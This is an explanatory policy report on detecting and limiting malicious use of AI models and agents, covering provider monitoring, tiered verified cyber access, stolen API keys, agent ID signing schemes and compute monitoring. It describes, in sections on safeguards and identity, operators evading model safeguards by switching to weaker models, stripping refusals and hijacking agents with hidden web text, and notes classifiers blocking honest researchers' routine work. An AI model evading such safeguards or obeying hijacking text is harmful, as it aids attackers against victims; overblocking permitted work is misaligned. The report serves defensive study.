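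Google can detect more attacks than a company that monitors only its own customers, because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins at other organisations. In 2026, Google found that criminals were planning mass attacks using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It was highly confident that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, partly because the attack code included tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini, so monitoring Gemini would not have revealed the plan. It worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and may have stopped the attacks.

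Microsoft also works on the problem in several ways, since it sells security products and runs a cloud service that hosts other companies' models. Its July 2026 report on hotel Wi-Fi attacks described what happened to the victims, while Anthropic's described how the same group used Claude. In early 2025, Microsoft named members of a group it calls Storm-2139 in a lawsuit over the use of stolen customer keys to get into its AI services and resell access. A lawsuit is slower than a ban, but it can identify the people behind the accounts, who could otherwise open new ones.

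Sharing findings matters because many operators use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. The dating app studio used Claude for conversation and other models for pictures and short replies. Anthropic told the companies behind those models what it had found, and told Apple and Google how the apps evaded their app store reviews.

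Companies also share findings with governments, and Google sometimes works with law enforcement. Guru and colleagues gave some of their results to the telecoms company Verizon for its annual report on data breaches, and are discussing with MITRE how its catalogue of attack techniques could cover agents that choose their own next step. These exchanges help defenders recognise known methods and operators, but are less useful against someone who changes accounts and addresses before the warning arrives.

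### Verified access to the strongest abilities

A classifier can recognise attack code but can't reliably tell why someone wants it. Anthropic had the same problem in biology, where researchers asked for help with toxins that could become medicines or weapons. It concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tiered access, which lets customers who prove who they are and what they do use abilities that the public can't. OpenAI announced its programme in February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and added tiers in April. The highest tier gave approved users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic was more cautious at that stage and gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios'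 *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

The two approaches have since become more alike. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model in June. The public version, Fable 5, had strict safeguards, while the new Mythos had fewer. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offered three tiers of access to Mythos and other recent models.

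| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; the US government helps with reviews |

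Applicants for the lowest tier verify their identity and describe their work. Penetration-testing firms that want Red Team Access also need evidence such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. All tiers still prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities. OpenAI requires individual members to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to add a physical security key, a small device that makes an account much harder to steal.

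Tiered access eases the base-rate problem because the provider can refuse exploit code to everyone it hasn't checked, instead of having to find the few attackers among all the people who ask for it. The provider may still approve the wrong person, or somebody may steal an approved account. Qualifications are better evidence of skill than of intentions. One member of GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that hunted for flaws in security products, was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company, for example.

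### What to make of the missing Fable and Mythos cases

Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases in its September 2026 report, a case of illicit distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging, but it could have several explanations.

The safeguards probably helped somewhat. The exception appears to be Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. It tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but the safeguards made the results worse and it eventually gave up. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is better evidence that the safeguards work than the absence of other cases, because it shows someone trying to misuse the strongest model and being put off.

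Attackers also had little opportunity to use Fable or Mythos. Fable was available for less than three months of the period the report covers, and Mythos was never open to the public. Many attackers may not have needed either model, since the ShinyHunters affiliates and others stole a lot of data with weaker ones.

Finally, a company can report only the misuse it found. An operator skilled enough to get past Fable's classifiers might also have escaped the investigators. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or novel, so they aren't a representative sample even of what it caught.

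Outsiders could help estimate what share of malicious operations a provider misses. If security firms and police independently discovered 20 criminal operations that used one provider's models, and the provider had already banned 12 of them, that would suggest it catches about 60%. This estimate would probably be too high, because the operations outsiders find tend to be careless ones that a provider would also find easily, but it would still be more informative than a count of bans. A provider could also hire testers to run realistic but harmless attack projects on its service, without warning its investigators, and publish how many the investigators caught.

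When only some models have strong safeguards, attackers can switch to others. Zhipu retreated to another provider and to one of Anthropic's older models, which was still on sale with weaker protection. Other attackers can move to open-weight models, where no provider is watching them. According to OpenAI, Chinese "cyber special operations" already emphasise models that run locally.

### Stolen keys

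Customer checks fail when the person using an account isn't the customer. Programs usually connect to an AI service with an API key, a long password that identifies the paying account. Anyone who copies the key can use the service through that account.

Anthropic points out that a criminal can sell a stolen key, use it for free computing, or hide behind its owner's identity. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political organisations, switched between stolen keys so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners. The provider may therefore have to distinguish a thief's requests from the legitimate owner's within the same account.

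Thieves have also done more than copy keys. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to get into a company's cloud account, turned on AI services, and requested more graphics hardware to run them. The cloud provider could have mistaken this for a customer starting an AI project.

The trade in cheap access also harms its customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold what it claimed was discounted access to Claude but gave customers a different model. The group also used its software to steal their real Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers.

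Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, which a seven-day expiry would have prevented. Anthropic already requires members of its verification programme to replace keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. Short-lived keys don't help much if the thief still has access to the victim's computer. Anthropic found software that kept collecting new login sessions as victims replaced the old ones.

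Providers can also watch for sudden changes in how a key is used. If a shop's key has been used for a customer service bot for a year and is then used to scan strangers' networks, the provider has good reason to suspend the key and call the shop. The check is harder when the stolen key belongs to a security firm, whose normal work already looks like an attack.

### The cost to privacy and honest researchers

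Monitoring works only if the provider can examine what its customers do. Some businesses arrange for a provider to keep none of their data, which protects trade secrets and personal information but makes it much harder to investigate an attack. Anthropic reports that state-linked biology researchers abused such arrangements to evade its controls. It therefore requires most members of its cyber programme to let it retain data, with exemptions for some organisations. It is also preparing an option for eligible organisations to store the data in cloud systems they control, which should reduce the risk of keeping it all with the provider.

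Investigators can see data from people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude. The requests included internal documents, working passwords and surveillance data about one person from cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic used this material to describe what the companies had done, but the users had no way of knowing that an American company would see their data. Governments benefit when providers can notice secret weapons research, but the same access lets providers see legitimate secrets, which should worry anyone who has them.

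Much of the harm from false alarms falls on honest security researchers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on investigating attacks to the weaker model. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions is consistent with his account. Security workers are a small share of all users, so the overall figure could stay low even if the classifiers flagged most of their requests.

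Verified access helps some of these researchers more than others. A large company can produce audits, certificates and a named testing team, while a self-taught researcher may have only a record of flaws reported under a nickname. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Small firms without an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw need at least a year of registration, two certified testers, and proof of recent work. Anthropic acknowledges that even approved users may be blocked from doing permitted work. An honest researcher without access has to wait for the review rather than try a stolen key, as a criminal can.

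## Would requiring agents to identify themselves help?

A provider knows which account an agent is using, but the people who run the websites it visits usually don't. With agent identification, they would know which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. This would help most when an agent has to request something, such as a payment or a new account. It would do very little against agents that break into systems.

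### What an agent ID contains

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) was an early proposal for agent identifiers, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *IDs for AI Systems*. They define an ID as an identifier (a unique string of characters) plus attributes (any useful information about the agent). The identifier refers to one "instance", roughly a single chat session or running agent, because two copies of the same agent can behave very differently if one has malicious instructions or has been hijacked. Many agents can share a version number, so it is only what *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a partial identifier.

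The attributes might include the company running the agent, a description of the model's abilities and limits, a record of past incidents, and a list of any agents that created this one or that it created. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", which links the agent to a legally responsible person or firm, and compares it to a car's licence plate. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only for a good reason.

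An ID is useless if anyone can copy it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues described three threats: an attacker could alter an ID on its way to the website, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption deals with the first and digital signatures with the second. Preventing the third requires tying the ID to the agent's messages.

### One signed request from start to finish

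Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by the name a program gives itself, which is easy to fake, and by their internet addresses, which change. Web Bot Auth adds a signature that websites can check. Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google, describe the scheme in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

Suppose a customer asks OpenAI's agent to book a hotel room.

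1. OpenAI has already created a pair of keys. It uses the private key to make signatures and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check them, at a standard address on its website.
2. When the agent opens the hotel's booking page, its software names chatgpt.com as the signer and signs the request. The signature covers the hotel's web address, the page, the type of request and the signer's name. A real request published by Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* also carried a one-time code and an expiry time one hour after signing.
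3. The hotel's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that protects it, gets the public key from chatgpt.com.
4. The server checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the signed details or used a different key. The server can also reject a request that has expired or whose one-time code it has seen before, which stops a thief from copying and resending it.
5. The server applies the hotel's rule. For example, signed agents from companies it knows may make bookings, while unsigned programs may only read public pages, and only slowly.

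The hotel now knows that the request came from someone with access to OpenAI's key, but not who the customer is or what they intend. If the booking turns out to be fraudulent, the hotel can send OpenAI the details, and OpenAI can look for the account. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an agent's identity, so the signature doesn't prove that an AI model was involved.

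Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, can vouch for its customers if it has checked them, but its signature shows only that Browserbase is the one vouching. The signature can't show that an agent's intentions are good, although Browserbase advertised the scheme as a secure way to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents.

### Adding the user's permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show whom an agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. The method extends the technology behind "log in with Google" buttons. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there, and then signs a delegation token, a digital permission slip that refers to both the user's identity and the agent's. The token can state what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

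An airline that receives the token checks that all three records are genuine and belong together, and that the purchase is within the limits. South and colleagues let an AI model translate the user's plain-language instructions into exact rules, but they have the user approve the rules and ordinary software enforce them, because they don't want to rely on a model to interpret the limits.

Enforcing the limits that users set for their agents gives honest users some protection against hijacking. Hidden text on a web page might cause an agent to try to spend $5,000, but a payment service that enforces a $500 limit will refuse the payment. The limit doesn't help when the user is a criminal, because criminals can give their own agents broad permissions.

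| Scheme | What a successful check shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Which company's key signed the request | The customer and their purpose |
| Instance ID | Which running agent is acting, and which agents it is linked to | Whether all the attached information is accurate |
| Delegation token | Which user gave permission, for what and until when | Whether the user is honest |

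### How far the schemes had got by late 2026

Large companies started using signed requests before the standard was finished. According to Crawlbase, a company that sells web-crawling services, Cloudflare added Web Bot Auth to its programme for verified bots in July 2025. Cloudflare then created a separate class of "signed agents" because, as its *The age of agents* explains, an agent acts for its user, while an ordinary bot acts for the company that runs it. The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs its agent's requests, that Google is experimenting with the scheme, and that Amazon's cloud division and the web-hosting company Vercel also check signatures.

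The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in October 2025. The group's finished specifications were due by the end of April 2026, but it adopted its first draft of the signing protocol only on 1 September, according to IETF records. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public card on which an agent's operator could state its identity, purpose and expected number of requests.

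Payment companies have also moved quickly. Cloudflare (2025) announced that American Express would use signed requests to help merchants recognise trusted agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists similar schemes from Visa, from Google, and from OpenAI with the payment company Stripe. Google's scheme records the user's consent in a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the purchase, so nobody can reuse consent for a train ticket to buy a laptop.

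The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still at an early stage of its work on agent identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on agents inside businesses. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST finished its guidance on protecting access tokens in September and published design principles for agent identity in October. But the proposal left external agents from untrusted sources, which matter most here, out of the project's first phase. Federal agencies also had no unified way to establish an agent's identity, said Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official who wants digital IDs for agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for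 AI Agents* (2026).

Some basic questions remain open. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions at the IETF's latest meeting about the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. This matters when an agent creates a second agent to do part of its work, because the website has to decide whether it needs to know about one or both.

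### Operators who won't register

The obvious objection is that malicious operators will not register. BOSSAI's operator ran altered models on local hardware to attack strangers, and would have had no reason to attach a signature. The hacktivist who used stolen AI keys against European political organisations would probably have been willing to use stolen IDs too. Others could register with false papers or pay someone with a clean record to register for them.

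Stolen IDs and hijacked agents can also lead investigators to innocent people. In 2024, Chan and colleagues warned that falsely accused people may lack the expertise to show what went wrong, and advised investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Supporters reply that the scheme can work without registering any criminals. If most honest agents sign their visits, a website can admit them and focus its checks on the rest. Suppose a site gets 10,000 agent visits a day, and 10 of them are malicious and unsigned. If no honest agents sign, one unsigned visit in 1,000 is malicious. If half of them sign, it is one in 500. If 99% sign, only about 110 unsigned visits remain, and one in 11 is malicious. Most of the benefit therefore comes only when nearly all honest agents sign.

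The larger difficulty is telling which unsigned visitors are agents. An agent can operate an ordinary web browser and look like a person, especially if it logs in with a person's password. If the same site also gets 100,000 human visits a day and can't tell them apart from unsigned agents, the 10 malicious visits are hidden among about 100,000 others, even if every honest agent signs. The site must then either let unsigned visitors in or make people prove that they are human. Puzzles meant to keep bots out are increasingly unreliable, and traps for unlabelled agents catch only some of them.

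Supporters also argue that IDs make abuse by registered agents easier to trace. In 2024, Chan and colleagues imagined a criminal whose agent creates several others to make scam phone calls. Each new agent's ID links back to the first, and the phone company records the ID with every call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links to the criminal's account. The IDs could also connect complaints that different companies would otherwise handle separately. The researchers concede that investigators could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so IDs might mainly save time. The criminal could also use an AI service that doesn't issue IDs, unless the phone company refuses calls without them.

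Some agents can be traced without registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes exposing an agent to a "canary", a distinctive piece of text or meaning, and having AI companies search their records for it to find the account responsible. Simple canaries use particular words, which an operator could filter out. Others rely on the meaning of the text and survive paraphrasing, so an operator who tries to remove them also makes the agent worse at its task. The method can trace an operator who refuses to register, but not one who runs the agent on their own computer, because no AI company would have records to search.

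### What email and website certificates suggest

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) compares signed agent requests to DKIM, a system in which mail servers sign outgoing email. The receiving server looks up the public key for the sender's domain and uses it to check that the message came from that domain. Spammers adapted by registering their own domains and signing their spam correctly.

Signing email still helped, because it made it harder to forge mail from a real address, such as a bank's. It also let mail companies judge each domain by its record, so a signature from an unknown domain doesn't earn much trust. Since February 2024, Gmail has required large senders to authenticate their messages. It can insist on this because so many senders need to reach its users. A few large payment companies or online shops could put similar pressure on agents to identify themselves.

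Website certificates have a similar history. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it is connected to the domain in the address bar, and prevents others from reading or changing the traffic. After browsers began to warn users about sites without certificates, and a service called Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic, nearly every serious website got one, and so did most phishing sites. A fake bank can have a valid certificate for its own misspelled address.

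A badge meant to certify more than an agent's identity can be worse than no badge. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. The economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites (cited in Chan et al., 2025). Dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and the checks were too weak to keep them out. An "approved agent" label could attract fraudsters for the same reason.

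This suggests that IDs help against abusers only if a blocked ID is expensive to replace. Suppose a fraudster can make $50 with each ID before a service blocks it. The fraud is profitable if a new ID costs $10, but not if it costs $100. An agent ID that requires only an email address would be as easy to replace as a spammer's web domain.

### Where a requirement could work

Payments are the most promising use for agent IDs. Payment companies already have to know who their customers are, can set spending limits, and have a clear point at which to refuse a transaction. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested requiring IDs for large transactions and for services that let agents contact people. They thought agents without IDs should still be able to use most services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests.

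Requiring each new agent account to be linked to a real person, even one whose name stays private, could make it harder for one person to pose as many. In 2025, Chan and colleagues gave the example of a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and using fake accounts to play them. Under such a rule, he would have needed many willing people or stolen identities. But the service would have to check human accounts too, or the agents would sign up as people.

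In business software, the same company can control both the agent and the systems the agent uses, so it can refuse any agent it hasn't registered. Many companies are far from doing this. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell from the records whether the person or the agent took an action. Companies also give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who copies them. One remedy is a token that works only with a second key, which the agent keeps and never sends, so an attacker who copies only the token can't use it.

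For consumers, NIST thinks the secure method must also be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this work was still at an early stage in August 2026.

### Attacks that never ask permission

An ID requirement can't stop an agent that gets in through a software flaw, as JADEPUFFER's agent first did. A signature rule on a dispatch company's website wouldn't have stopped BOSSAI's agents either, because they got into the company's database with a default password. JADEPUFFER's agent also used an administrator's password, and a database that accepted logins only from approved machines might have refused it. But that is ordinary access control, which would work equally well against a human thief.

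Separate channels for agents would also restrict only the agents that use them. In 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed "agent channels", which would let a service shut out agents during an emergency, such as the spread of an AI-driven worm, without shutting out people. This could stop legitimate agents from spreading the worm by accident, but an attacker's own agents would use the channel meant for people or bypass both.

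### Privacy and gatekeepers

Agent IDs could reveal a lot about their users. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of this information. But if the agent used the same ID everywhere, companies could combine what each knew. A leaked database of IDs could also help attackers identify rich users' agents and place hidden commands on the sites those agents visit.

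These risks fall mostly on honest users, since criminals will avoid registering if they can. To reduce them, an agent could use a different ID for each service. South and colleagues also describe credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs, such as that a verified adult approved a purchase. But the more thoroughly a scheme prevents companies from connecting an agent's activities, the less it helps them spot one agent abusing several services. An intermediary that can connect those activities when there is evidence of a crime would be a reasonable compromise, though a government could force it to reveal more.

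The other worry is that a few companies will decide which agents may use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signed requests are useful but objects that the current design puts Cloudflare in charge of admission. Crawlbase notes that Cloudflare introduced the signatures the same day it began blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a trial in which websites could charge them for access. Crawlbase's business depends on access to websites, so it has an interest in the dispute, but so does Cloudflare. A small developer's honest agent could be blocked or charged for access because a large company hasn't heard of it.

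The signing method doesn't require a gatekeeper, since anyone with a domain can publish a key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favors identifiers that agents' owners can generate without any central provider. These would keep the web open to newcomers, but a criminal could generate a new one every minute. Websites could partly solve this by setting low limits for unknown agents and raising them as the agents build up a good record. A website might let an agent buy a $20 train ticket on its first day but not open 50 accounts. Patient criminals could still build up a record before abusing it, but they would lose weeks of work each time an ID was blocked.

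## Can monitoring computing power find malicious agents?

An operator who refuses to register an agent still needs hardware to run it. Compute monitoring, which tracks who uses large amounts of that hardware, could reveal someone who trains a powerful model or runs thousands of agents. It would probably miss someone who runs a dozen, because that takes no more hardware than many honest businesses rent.

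### Why AI hardware is easier to regulate than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons to regulate hardware. Large-scale AI work is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them. Officials can count chips and the operations those chips perform. Finally, only a few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

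Early monitoring proposals mostly focused on the companies building the most advanced models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government require cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, to check who their AI customers are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud companies also record how much computing power each customer uses, work out whether the customer is training a model, and help enforce the rules. Other proposals would require developers to report large training runs, or require chips to have features that show their location.

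### What became of the 2024 proposal

The United States came close to requiring checks on cloud customers. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required American companies that rent out servers, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Companies would have had to hand over foreign customers' names and internet addresses, according to Fortune (2024), and report those training large AI models that could help with hacking.

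The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, so their original purpose was quite close to finding malicious agents. The reports on AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

The proposal has apparently never become a binding rule. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed it as unfinished in 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In September 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud* urged Congress to order BIS to finish the rule but leave out the reports on AI training. By spring 2026, American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

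Another 2024 proposal would have required developers of frontier models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the government (Shepardson, *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*, Reuters). It relied on Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

American lawmakers have since concentrated on China. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a draft House bill, would bring back identity checks for foreign customers, this time to find out whether certain foreign organisations are training AI models in American data centres. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that customers use through the cloud.

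BIS acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

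The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to roughly 760 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. One H100 scores about 15,800. A gang that rents eight chips is far below the threshold, and a gang based in France or Brazil isn't covered.

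### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, another bill aimed at China, would require a way to tell whether smugglers have moved exported AI chips. The Commerce Department could choose inspections, statements from companies, or location signals.

A location signal can work by timing a chip's replies to a trusted server. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

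In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says association member Nvidia privately told him that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing from Nvidia. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which would give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

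The bill may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip measures to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location checks as a way to find smuggled chips, and they are reasonable for that purpose. But they don't show what a chip is doing. A chip in an approved data centre in Ohio would pass every location check while running an agent that was breaking into hospital networks.

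### How little computing power an agent needs

Biden's order set the reporting threshold for most models at 10^26 training operations. A training run of that size would occupy about 32,000 H100 chips for three months, if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Very few organisations could carry out such a run, and none could keep it secret.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The parameters of an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits each. They fit on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, or on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each.

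A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. Writing 10 million tokens takes 1.4 × 10^18 operations, about 70 million times fewer than the training threshold of 10^26. The graphics card has to read the model's full 35 gigabytes for each token. If it can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, it writes about 29 tokens a second and finishes in about four days.

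This leaves out the text the agent reads, such as web pages and the results of its commands. If it reads 20 tokens for every one it writes, the total rises 21-fold, but it is still tiny beside a large training run. The table compares several jobs for the same model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

| Job for a 70-billion-parameter model | Operations | Compared with 10^26 |
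|---|---|---|
| An agent writes 10 million tokens | 1.4 × 10^18 | 70 million times fewer |
| The agent also reads 200 million tokens | 2.9 × 10^19 | 3.4 million times fewer |
| Someone trains the model further on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 2.4 million times fewer |
| Someone trains it further on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^23 | 240 times fewer |
| 10,000 agents read and write this much every day for a year | 1.1 × 10^26 | About the same |

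If all 12 of BOSSAI's agents had used computing power as fast as the agents in the last row, they would have needed nearly 800 years to use as much as one training run at the threshold. Lowering the threshold a thousandfold would still not have caught them, and it would have added many honest companies and universities to the list.

### What monitoring could still catch

The 10,000 agents in the table would need about 8,500 H100s, which draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,000 American homes. A cloud company would notice a customer this large and could reasonably ask what the chips were for. No known malicious project is close to this size, but an operator who wanted to attack most of the internet at once might need a fleet this large.

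Monitoring could also reveal someone heavily retraining a strong model. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens would take about 400 H100s for a month. Criminal suppliers had largely given up training models by 2024, so states and large companies are more likely to try this. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing power that monitoring would not detect it.

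A government could also use reports of large training runs to learn about a powerful new model months before its release. It could then test the model and warn the owners of vulnerable systems before attackers had access to anything similar.

Servers that attackers rent under false names are the most realistic target for monitoring, but they are hard to identify by the size of the rental. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues paid, a server that can run an agent costs roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, and plenty of small businesses spend that much. To catch an attacker with one server, a cloud company would have to check nearly every customer.

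Some attackers would still pass identity checks. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that criminals will lie and can get servers with stolen cards, stolen identities or hijacked accounts. This is a strong objection to relying on identity checks to keep criminals out, but a weaker one to using them, like agent IDs, to make crime more expensive and easier to trace.

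Identity checks would also cover ordinary servers, which attackers need even when their model runs elsewhere. JADEPUFFER's operator and one ShinyHunters affiliate both used such servers. Checks limited to customers who rent AI chips would miss most servers like these.

### What a cloud company can see without reading data

Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud companies already measure how much computing power each customer uses, because they charge for it. The companies also know what hardware a customer has rented, for how long, how the customer pays, and where the customer logs in from. They can see how much data enters and leaves their networks and which addresses it goes to, even when encryption hides the contents.

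These records are often sufficient to distinguish training a model from running one. A large training run keeps many chips busy for weeks and sends a constant flow of data between them. Agents use chips less evenly, and copies of an agent on different machines don't need to exchange much data.

A cloud company's usage records don't show what an agent is for. Two customers might each rent four chips and run the same open-weight model day and night, one to answer questions about parcels and the other to write phishing emails. The provider of a commercial model can examine the requests, but the cloud company has only the usage records, so it is more prone to false alarms.

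An agent that attacks directly from a rented server is easier to notice. If a customer registered as an accountancy firm starts contacting 50,000 strangers' machines a night, the hosting company has good reason to suspend the server and ask for an explanation, which a legitimate scanning business could give. Attackers can avoid this scrutiny by sending the traffic through hijacked machines elsewhere.

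Cloud companies in the United States face legal obstacles to sharing such suspicions with the government. Sponsors of the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, say existing law stops these companies from disclosing customers' content or records. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. One of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, also said it would require companies to verify users' identities, which doesn't match that description. Voluntary reporting would help most with companies that already look for abuse.

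### Hijacked machines, home hardware and foreign clouds

Identity checks don't stop attackers who hijack hardware, because the registered customer is the victim. A cloud company can catch some hijackings by calling the account's owner when the account orders AI chips for the first time. But when the hijacked machine is in a university laboratory, nobody outside the building is measuring its computing use.

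An attacker could also gather a lot of hardware by hijacking machines, without any one company seeing more than a few of the chips. The connections between such machines are too slow for training a very large model, which requires constant exchanges of data. But separate agents need to exchange almost no data, so hijacked machines work well for running a fleet of them, one of the few malicious projects that monitoring might otherwise catch.

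Monitoring can't cover home hardware, because people already own the cards and a rule about new chips won't add reporting to old ones. The main drawback for attackers is that a few cards at home are slow, as BOSSAI's operator found.

Operators who need more computing power can rent it from a foreign company that doesn't check its customers, much as spammers chose McColo. The US government has some power over these companies because they want American chips. The November 2026 rule already applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing customers from evading restrictions through data centres in third countries. The government could likewise require companies that buy American chips to check their customers. This would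 work best on large new data centres and would do little about small hosts with a few second-hand cards.

### The surveillance objection

Critics worry that these rules would give governments a list of who is using the world's computers. In April 2024, Kevin Allison and Paul Triolo wrote in Lawfare that the American proposal could raise concerns abroad about privacy, dependence on American technology companies, and the reach of American law. *How to Regulate the Cloud* reports that civil society groups also argued that the reports on AI training did not address a proven risk and would be hard to administer.

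A fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replies in Issues in Science and Technology that customer checks would not show the government what is on anyone's server. The fellow compares them to the checks banks make, which the fellow does not consider surveillance of customers' finances.

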